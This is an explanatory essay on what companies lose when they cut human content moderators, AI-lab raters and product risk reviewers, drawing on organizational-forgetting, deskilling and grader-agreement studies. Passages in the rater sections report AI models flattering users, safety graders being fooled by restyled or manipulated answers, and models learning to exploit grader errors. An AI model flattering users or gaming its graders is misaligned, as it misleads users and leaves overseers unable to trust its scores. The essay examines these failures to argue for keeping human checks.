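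The company should also decide how much each type of mistake matters before it sees the results. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it also called back more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. That is five to six extra callbacks for each extra cancer found. Many people would accept this in cancer screening, where a further examination usually shows whether a woman has cancer. They might not accept the same ratio for account bans if hardly anyone gets a human appeal.

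Even a good test before the cut can't show how people evading review will adapt. Meta lists scams and drug sales, where sellers constantly change their tactics, among the work better suited to AI. Software can respond quickly to a new trick, but it also lets a scammer experiment. If the software catches 95% of scam posts, someone who tries 20 versions of a post has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the chances are independent. The scammer can then reuse that version until the company notices, while a test on last month's posts would still show a 95% catch rate.

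After the cut, the company could keep sending a small random share of posts through human review and compare them with the posts reviewed by software. A rise in violent posts caused by a war would appear in both groups, so a rise in only the automated group would probably be due to the software. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes Pinterest's system for daily measurement. Such a system could reveal a large difference much sooner than Meta's half-yearly reports, provided that people still check the labels.

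The comparison should also cover the work reviewers do between decisions. Before closing a team, a company could list who contacts the team and why, then send similar questions through the new process and time the answers.

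## Rebuilding a review team

A company that cuts its reviewers may find that its software does worse than they did, and decide to hire again. Hiring the same number of people won't immediately restore the same capacity. Recruiters have to find people who read the right languages and can cope with the material. New reviewers then need training, and the people who would have trained them may have left in the same cut.

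New staff also lack the old team's contacts. An investigator has to build relationships with researchers, police and child safety groups one at a time. Twitter had lost such contacts by the time Stanford researchers tried to reach it in 2023.

An organization can also lose the reasons for past decisions. Suppose reviewers for one country left up a word that is a slur elsewhere because friends in that country use it as a joke. If they recorded only "no violation", a new team can't tell whether this was a deliberate exception or a common mistake. The team may start deleting the word and learn the reason only from complaints.

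### What shipyards and aircraft plants lost

Economists have measured similar losses in factories, where they can count the hours of work that go into each product. They use the term "organizational forgetting" when a company's experience loses value over time. This can happen because experienced workers leave, even if no individual forgets anything.

The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple measured a yard's experience with a simple rule:

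experience this month = r × experience last month + last month's output

If r is 1, a ship finished three years ago counts as much toward a yard's experience as one finished last month, and if r is lower, it counts for less. According to a passage quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, yards lost an estimated 15% to 25% of their experience a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year.

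Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, which "may well be zero". The passage quoted by kingcnut gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69% of the knowledge after a year. With this data, Thompson could account for changes in what the yards built. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more hours at first, and those hours can look like forgetting if the switch is ignored.

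Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* used Lockheed's records of the labor that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners the company built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours rose again, even though Lockheed was still building planes. Its output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and when an aircraft company starts hiring again after a slump, it often can't rehire the workers it laid off.

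Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, which leaves 61% after a year. The 39% loss is in experience, not productivity. In Benkard's model, doubling experience cuts the labor needed per plane by 35% to 40%, so this loss would raise the labor for the next plane by roughly 36% to 43%.

A strike in late 1977 doesn't explain the rise in labor hours well, because hours peaked again in March 1980. Paying idle workers during the slump doesn't explain it well either, because hours would then have peaked when output was lowest. Part of the rise did come from a new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage. Only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other, even though Lockheed built both in the same plants. A platform that rewrites its rules while rebuilding its team may lose experience both because some reviewers don't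 return and because those who do will have to relearn part of the job.

Other economists doubt that forgetting is this important. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski argue that simpler explanations can account for the productivity losses that earlier researchers attributed to forgetting. Together with Thompson's results, their argument is a good reason not to apply any single monthly rate of forgetting to a review team.

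Labor hours also can't measure a loss of judgment. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) and argued that designing a nuclear weapon requires tacit knowledge as well as documents and computer programs. Designers learned how far to trust their programs by comparing predictions with test results. If design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, later designers would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

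Reviewers likewise learn where moderation software goes wrong by seeing its mistakes, and a new team would have to learn this again. But a review team can see thousands of cases a day, while weapons designers saw few tests, so a platform should regain that knowledge much faster.

### Evidence from ambulance crews and surgeons

The Lockheed figures are hard to apply to review work. Aircraft workers could spend four weeks on one assembly, so they rarely repeated some tasks, while a moderator may judge hundreds of posts a day. Moderators who keep working probably lose little skill at judging common violations, but more at judging kinds they see once a year. Platforms also change their rules more often than Lockheed changed its planes, so some of what departing reviewers know would soon have become outdated anyway.

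Ambulance work is a closer comparison, because small crews make quick decisions about individual cases. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) measured the time from dispatch to hospital for injured patients in Mississippi, controlling for the type of injury, the location and the treatment given. Ambulance companies carried over about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, so only about 25% remained after a year.

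Because the records identified each paramedic, David and Brachet could separate the effect of fading skills from the effect of departures. Companies kept 77% of the value of current employees' experience each quarter, but only 37% of former employees'. At those rates, 35% would remain after a year for employees who stayed and 2% for those who left. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the forgetting, so refresher courses for the remaining staff would address the smaller part of the problem.

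The effect on patients was much smaller than these percentages suggest. A paramedic with 50% more experience took about 40 seconds less on a job that averaged 36 minutes. If the same relationship holds for larger changes, a company that lost three-quarters of its experience would take about two and a half minutes longer per job. Speed is also a poor measure of whether the crew treated the patient correctly, and for reviewers, accuracy often matters more than speed.

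| Work | Experience kept each month | Kept after a year without new work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime ships, first estimate | 75–85% | 3–14% | Argote and colleagues |
| Wartime ships, later estimate | 94–97%, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly all | Thompson; kingcnut |
| Lockheed L-1011 | 96% | 61% | Benkard |
| Ambulance runs | About 89% | 24% | David and Brachet |

A company that rehires its former reviewers avoids much of the loss from turnover, but the reviewers may be out of practice. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* (Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab, 2026) measured this effect in American military doctors who returned to ordinary practice after combat deployments. The military assigned deployments nearly at random, so the doctors who went were unlikely to be systematically worse than those who stayed.

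In the first two months after a surgeon's return, 48% more patients than before were readmitted to the hospital. Surgeons were back to normal within six months, but obstetricians performed more cesarean sections than before for up to nine months, which Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgment. A rebuilt review team could similarly review as many posts as before while deciding doubtful ones differently. Its manager should therefore count its decisions and also compare them with the old team's.

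How much people forget also depends on the type of task. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports a laboratory experiment in which people learned to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. Forgetting could be considerable for step-by-step procedures but negligible for tasks that need continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. Returning moderators may therefore need to relearn the steps in a review tool. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still recognize a threat written in slang, since that fits neither category.

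### Skill loss among reviewers who stay

After a cut, the remaining reviewers usually work with more automation, which may weaken their ability to work without it. The most widely discussed evidence comes from doctors who check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The software was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

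The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

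A fall this large would matter in review work too. But the study had no comparison group of centers that never introduced AI, so it can't establish that the software caused the fall. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues report that Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. This could have changed the kind of patients as well as the pace of work. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking during each examination, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

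Even with AI switched on, doctors found growths in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any software. Perhaps they had become less attentive even with its help, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

The decline was also uneven. Five female doctors performed 27% of the later examinations without AI but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detection, and the decline among the 14 men was not statistically significant. Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest, as expected if those high rates were partly luck. The average number of advanced growths, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

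Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline at a Japanese center that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, they compared 2,356 AI-assisted examinations with 2,356 similar ones done without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding growths before AI arrived continued to improve without it, and weaker ones showed no significant change. This study ran much longer than the Polish one but covered only one center, whose doctors may have trained or shared work differently.

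*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, suggests that the software may have drawn doctors' attention to trivial growths. Doctors working without AI found more large growths than those working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. If distraction explains the difference, the doctors had kept their skills but used them less well while the software was on. A moderator who looks mainly at what software highlights could likewise miss a threat elsewhere in the same post.

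Two conflicting studies don't settle the matter, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish one. Moderators may also be at greater risk of losing skill than these doctors, who still looked at the whole bowel. Moderation software often decides which posts reviewers see, so reviewers may go months without practice in finding violations that nobody has flagged, a skill they would need if the software failed.

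A company could test for this by giving reviewers a random sample of posts, with no scores or highlights, before it introduces the software and every few months afterward. It should introduce the software to different groups at different times. If only the groups that have it get worse, the software is a more likely cause than a change in the posts.

### How long rebuilding takes

Suppose a company cuts a team of 100 reviewers to 40 and then decides to restore it. Ten new people start after a month and ten more each month after that. Each does no useful work on the first day, a third of a full reviewer's work after one month, two-thirds after two months and all of it after three. The company fills its 100 posts after six months, but the team then has the capacity of only 80 full reviewers and doesn't get back to 100 until nine months have passed.

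This calculation excludes trainers' time and assumes that nobody leaves. Suppose instead that every five newcomers need one experienced reviewer's full attention for their first three months, and that 3% of the staff leave each month.

| Months after the decision | Posts filled, simple case | Capacity, simple case | Posts filled, with departures | Capacity, with trainers and departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
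| 1 | 50 | 40 | 49 | 37 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 66 | 40 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 89 | 64 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| 11 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

With training time and departures included, the team reviews less in the first two months than if the company had hired nobody. After three months, it has 26 more people but almost exactly the capacity it started with, so a manager who expects results by then might wrongly conclude that hiring doesn't help. The company fills its posts after eight months. Capacity levels off at 92 after eleven months because some reviewers are always new or training others.

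Hiring faster helps only if the company has enough trainers. If it hired all 60 people at once, training them would occupy 12 of the 40 remaining reviewers, leaving 28 to review posts at first. If the cut had left only five people able to train, they could handle 25 newcomers at a time, or about eight a month. A company that expects to rebuild should therefore keep its trainers, even if they review fewer posts than others.

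The table also treats reviewers as interchangeable. If the cut removed all eight Arabic speakers, the company can't train Arabic reviewers at the normal pace until it finds someone who can check their work. It might be able to review 95% of its posts but none of those in Arabic. Capacity measures only how many posts the team handles, and the team's accuracy in doubtful cases may take longer to recover, as it did among the obstetricians.

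### Keeping some capacity in reserve

Facebook recovered quickly in late 2020 because it had kept its contractors on full pay. To do the same, the organization in the example would have to pay 60 people who do no reviewing, which makes sense for a few months but not for several years. Three cheaper measures would preserve part of the capacity.

A company can keep a small reserve of former reviewers who still practise. Suppose 20 of them move to other jobs in the company but review one day a week, which costs as much as four full-time reviewers. In an emergency they can return at once, raising the team from 40 to 60, so the company needs only 40 new people to reach 100. The company can also have reviewers write down the reasons for difficult decisions. If each reviewer decides 100 posts an hour and spends two minutes explaining one of them, the full team gives up about 3% of its time. Suppose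 these notes shorten training from three months to two.

The third option is a contract that allows recall. The company pays each of the 60 dismissed reviewers a tenth of their salary to remain available, and when it recalls them, half return after a month. The comparison uses the simple case, without trainers or departures, and assumes that everyone who returns works at full capacity. Missing work is the total shortfall until the team is back to 100 reviewers, measured in months of work by one reviewer at full capacity.

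| Measure | Yearly cost, in full-time reviewers | Months to full capacity | Missing work, in reviewer-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 330 |
| Reserve of 20, one day a week | 4 | 7 | 180 |
| Written reasons | 3 before the cut, 1 after | 8 | 300 |
| Recall contracts for 60 | 6 | 6 | 150 |

On these assumptions, the reserve prevents the loss of 150 reviewer-months of work per rebuild and costs 48 reviewer-months a year, so it breaks even at about one rebuild every three years. Recall contracts save 180 per rebuild and cost 72 a year, so they break even at one rebuild every two and a half years. If the harm from a missing month of review far exceeds a reviewer's monthly salary, either could be worth paying for even if rebuilds are less frequent.

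The company needs people to label random samples anyway, to measure prevalence and check the software. If reservists do this as their weekly work, the extra cost of the reserve may be close to zero. They also get practice with posts that the software didn't flag, and can train newcomers from the first day of an emergency.

Reviewing one day a week may not keep reservists fully in practice. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that doubling a surgeon's recent number of operations cut readmissions by 17%, so halving that number would raise readmissions by about 20%. Judging posts differs from surgery, but a company should still test its reservists on difficult cases rather than assume they are as good as full-time reviewers.

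Recall contracts are the least certain of the three. The best reviewers are likely to find other jobs first, and those who return will have had no practice in the meantime. If only a quarter of the 60 came back, reaching full capacity would take about eight months, and the contracts would save only about 100 reviewer-months. Recall is harder when reviewers work for a vendor, because the platform doesn't employ the people it would want back. It could instead pay the vendor to keep a named group available and run a test recall once a year to check that they still are.

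Written reasons save the least reviewer time in the example, but they also help a new team see why an exception exists, and the company can give them to a language model. The notes should include the facts that mattered and what would have changed the decision, since a newcomer learns very little from "no violation" alone. They will go out of date unless someone marks the ones that a rule change has overturned.

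A company that can afford only one measure should usually choose the reserve, because reservists can review posts and explain the old decisions. The company should pick reservists for their languages and specialties as well as their speed. A reserve of 20 people with no Arabic speaker can't take over when the software fails in Arabic.

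## Human raters at AI laboratories

AI laboratories also pay large teams of reviewers, who judge AI models' answers rather than users' posts. Laboratories use these judgements to train their models and to check whether a new version is better than the old one. In 2025, xAI and a contractor for Google dismissed hundreds of raters, and AI models have taken over part of the rating. At the same time, laboratories have looked for more raters with professional knowledge.

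### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. A rater might write a good answer for the model to imitate, or choose the better of two answers the model wrote. Raters also score single answers against a written guideline and check factual claims against reliable sources. For a question like this, the laboratory might pay a doctor to judge whether the advice is sound. The contractors who worked on Google's Gemini chatbot edited, rewrote and tested its responses, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025).

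No laboratory can ask a person about every answer a model gives in training. It therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would choose. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of answers that score high.

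OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that about 40 contractors wrote examples and ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so a model that perfectly imitated one rater would still often disagree with another.

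A few dozen people and their mistakes can influence millions of answers in this way. If raters tend to choose the longer answer when they are tired, the reward model learns to reward length. People's approval can also mislead, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

An automated grader can read the same guideline as a rater and make the same choice. The laboratory can train a reward model on the grader's choices or use the grader's scores directly as the reward. The saving is large. xAI has offered its raters $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost $375,000 to $830,000 in pay alone if each took five minutes. Somebody still has to write the guideline and check that the grader applies it correctly.

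### The cuts at xAI and GlobalLogic

On September 12, 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 people on its data annotation team (Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025)). The team had 1,500 members, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. It categorized raw data and added context so that Grok could learn from it (Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*). xAI paid the dismissed staff until their contracts ended, or until November 30 at the latest, but cut off their access to its systems immediately, which left no time for a handover. Staff had just taken skills tests that were supposed to decide their future roles, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*.

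xAI did not say that software was replacing these people. Its email, quoted by The Week (2025), announced an "expansion and prioritisation of our specialist AI tutors" and said that xAI no longer needed most of its generalists. The next day it promised to increase its specialist team tenfold, with jobs in fields such as medicine, finance and safety.

The team had also been growing fast. Entrepreneur reported that it had gained about 700 people since February, which implies that it had about 800 then. The cut left about 1,000 annotators, still more than xAI had seven months earlier. The growth in specialists may have stopped since, as Miller (2026) reported in June in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that xAI had paused hiring for the team that trains Grok. xAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

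The reasons for the cuts to Google's raters are harder to establish. GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search results and added "super raters" for its AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Many of those hired to improve the AI products had advanced degrees. In the summer of 2025, more than 200 contractors, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs without warning. Goreja (2025), citing Wired, wrote that some feared they had trained the system that replaced them.

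According to Wired, GlobalLogic told one dismissed rater that the project was ramping down, but many of the workers thought they were dismissed because of their campaign for better pay and job security. That dispute had started months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions, and that GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on "social spaces". The union filed a complaint alleging that the company was silencing workers.

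xAI replaced one kind of rater with another, and GlobalLogic's dismissals could have come from automation, a shrinking project, retaliation or a combination of these, so neither case is clear evidence that automated graders replaced people. Neither company published a measure of rating quality from before and after its cut.

Specialists don't fully replace generalists. A doctor can tell whether a model's advice about ibuprofen is correct, but may not notice that a patient wouldn't understand it. A generalist is more likely to notice that, but also more likely to approve a fluent answer that is medically wrong. Laboratories have had good reason to want more specialists as their models improved, because fewer people can find the remaining mistakes. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and grade AI models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million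 a day.

### How closely graders match people

Automated graders do best when someone has already written down the correct answer. In 2025, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues had people and AI graders grade the same free-form answers that models gave to difficult exam questions. Even small models agreed with people almost perfectly when they were given the correct answers, but the graders agreed with people poorly without them. For computer code and formal proofs, a laboratory can often run tests or a proof checker instead of using a grader. It still needs people to write good questions and check that the tests cover what matters.

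Ordinary conversation usually has no correct answer, so the natural standard is how often people agree with each other. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that, excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 also tended to favor longer answers and to let the order of the answers affect its choice. A laboratory can reduce the order effect by showing each pair in both orders. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the case is strong for using them in most comparisons of style and helpfulness, in languages where a laboratory has checked them.

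Safety judgements are riskier to automate, because the answers that matter most may come from a model or user trying to get past the grader. In a 2025 study, Francisco Eiras and colleagues tested graders that decide whether an answer is harmful. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a grader missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points. Deliberate manipulation made some graders pass every harmful answer. Measuring average accuracy on ordinary conversations would not have revealed either weakness.

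Laboratories already rely on automated safety grading in research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. It warned that evaluations such as Petri, in which AI models probe another model and score its behavior, are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The agents could have found training methods that improve the scores more than the behavior.

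Expert work is even harder to grade automatically. For GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, professionals in 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as legal briefs and engineering plans. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71%. Despite the small gap, OpenAI considered the grader less reliable than the experts and did not use it as a replacement.

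Scores on general benchmarks are a poor guide to what an expert would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Models have a particular weakness in judging research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could judge the soundness of 327 proposals that experts had also judged. On average, the models approved about 65% of the proposals that experts considered weak. When told to be stricter, the models caught 85% of the weak ones. But their overall score, which counts both kinds of mistake, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they must also have rejected many good proposals. The stricter instructions made the models reject far more proposals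 but improved their ability to tell good from bad much less.

| Task | Grader agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers, with the correct answer supplied | Almost always | Almost always |
| Chat answers, ties left out (2023) | 85% | 81% |
| Professional work (2025) | 66% | 71% |
| AI safety proposals, clearest cases (2026) | 60% | 77% |

The rows come from different tests with different ways of choosing cases, so small differences between rows mean little. The test in the last row is the most relevant to whether AI laboratories can automate the review of their own safety work.

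### Judging AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

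At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's favorite 60% of the time. For a human comparison, Baig and colleagues randomly drew scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first. These scores matched the first researcher's favorite in 77% of pairs. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

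A test of 92 pairs gives each model's score a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the chance of at least one scoring 60% or more would still have been about 40%. The researchers' lead over Fable 5 is 17 points, with a margin of roughly 13 because the human figure is also an estimate. The true margins are wider because many pairs share a proposal. The researchers were probably better than the best model, but the test can't show by how much or rank models that scored a few points apart. A test would need about 195 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing.

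Fable 5 seems to have been doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall score, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues' explanation is that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A laboratory might therefore get better judgements from existing models by changing what it shows them.

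Other shortcuts were harder to remove. Reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated confidence by up to 25 points. When given examples of earlier human choices, the models often looked for techniques a particular researcher liked instead of learning what made a proposal good.

The test may also have been unusually hard for AI models because of how Baig and colleagues chose the proposals. Opus 4.6 had graded earlier drafts, and only the ones it rated well remained. Other models trained in similar ways may rate proposals similarly, so the ones that reached the researchers could differ mostly in ways that such models don't detect. An unfiltered batch would have included proposals that any model could identify as bad.

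The researchers had limitations too. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web. In recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about earlier work. A careful model with web access could help with both. But another 44% came from different views about what would work or what mattered. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

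Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model will judge research well because it does well on other tasks.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on a related skill, research taste in experimental work. Someone who runs experiments can see the result of one before choosing the next, but someone judging a safety proposal has to estimate its value without that feedback, which may never come. A laboratory shouldn't treat a model's success at experimental work as evidence that it can judge proposals.

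### When the grader shares the model's mistakes

Two graders that agree may both be right, or they may have learned the same mistake. Suppose 100 of a model's answers contain a serious fault, and each of two graders catches 80 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both catch 64, only one catches another 32, and neither catches the remaining 4. If they make the same mistakes, they miss the same 20. The second pair never disagrees about a faulty answer, so it looks more reliable, although it misses five times as many faults.

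Research from 2025 suggests that AI models are often closer to the second case. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time. Some wrong answers also tempt people, so shared training doesn't explain the whole difference. But the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying a grader from a competitor may therefore give a laboratory less independence than it expects.

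Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This extends earlier findings of self-preference, in which a grader prefers its own text.

Some self-preference is justified, because a good model's own answer may be the better one. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using questions with known answers. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were correct. When a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer, but letting it reason at length reduced this tendency. A grader may therefore show little overall bias and still be unreliable on the questions its developer most needs to check.

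Training on an automated grader's scores makes shared errors worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly approves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he describes as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even though that may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression from using the model and reading others' reactions, and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained it. A reward model trained on human choices can also reward the wrong things, but the people who made those choices can look at the new answers and change their minds.

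### Which raters a laboratory still needs

The evidence supports replacing most raters who compare everyday answers or mark answers against a known solution, but not experts who judge work that nobody can check. For safety judgements, it supports using automated graders to search large numbers of answers while people examine a sample of both the answers the graders flag and those they pass. Laboratories need people to do this even when the grader is very accurate, because statistical corrections for its mistakes depend on fresh human labels.

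| Task | Work to automate | Work to keep with people | Sign that more raters are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Nearly all marking | Writing questions, answers and tests | Models pass tests with solutions that don't work |
| Style and helpfulness | Most comparisons | A random sample in each main language | People stop preferring the versions that score higher |
| Safety | First search of all answers | Doubtful cases and a sample of passed answers | Rewording an answer changes the verdict |
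| Expert work | Checks for missing parts and factual errors | Final judgement of quality | Experts often reverse the grader's choice |

A laboratory could notice such signs by having people compare 200 randomly chosen pairs of answers each month without seeing the grader's choices. If the grader normally agrees with them 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a fall to 70% would stand out. Having two people judge each pair would help show whether the grader has got worse or the questions have become harder, since people would also disagree more about harder questions.

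The laboratory should also compare versions of its model in this way during training. If the automated score keeps rising but people don't like the answers any better, the model is probably learning to exploit the grader's errors. The laboratory then needs raters who can work out what the grader is rewarding, because more automated grading won't help. If it has dismissed everyone who knew the old guideline, it will have to train new raters first.

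## Testers who review a product before its release

Raters judge a model's answers to questions that other people wrote. Red-teamers and product risk reviewers have to come up with their own questions, because they are looking for faults that nobody has foreseen. Their work protects users only if the company will delay a launch because of what they find. Users can lose this protection if the company dismisses its testers, or if it keeps them but lets product teams launch without their approval.

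### Meta's product risk reviews

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's risk reviews, and the company could not release a new feature widely until the reviewers approved it. In May 2025, NPR reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from software, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

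Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex problems. According to the documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young users. Both could be true, since many changes to a teenager's account settings are harmless. But somebody has to separate the harmless changes from the harmful ones, and the software depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire.

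Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, 50 of which carry a serious risk. If people rush to review all 1,000, they might stop 35 of the risky ones. Now suppose they review only the 100 changes that the questionnaire selects, including 40 of the risky ones. With more time for each, they catch 90% of those, or 36. The company has cut its manual reviews by 90% without letting more risky changes through. But if the questionnaire selects only 30 of the risky changes, reviewers stop 27, and 23 get through instead of the original 15.

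Meta said it audits the automated decisions, which could reveal sorting errors. In the better case above, ten of the 900 changes that nobody reviewed are risky. An audit of 90 of those 900 would include one risky change on average, and none about a third of the time. The auditor would also have to recognize the risk that the questionnaire missed.

Meta defended the change largely on grounds of speed. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, wrote that it would simplify decisions. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated effort and that companies need it to move quickly without losing quality, but she also wanted people to check the software.

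Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. Better software would only partly address these objections, because teams that want to launch quickly would still have an incentive to describe their projects as routine.

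*Does Meta Care About User Safety*, published by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that risk assessment requires expertise in several fields. It also notes that Meta changed its chatbots' behavior only after journalists reported that they had engaged in sexual conversations with minors. But Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved internal guidelines that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, so the example doesn't show that human review works better.

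In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) put the number at more than 100, while Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) described it as unspecified. The cuts affected product risk program managers, among others, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. Protti told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process had made the results more accurate.

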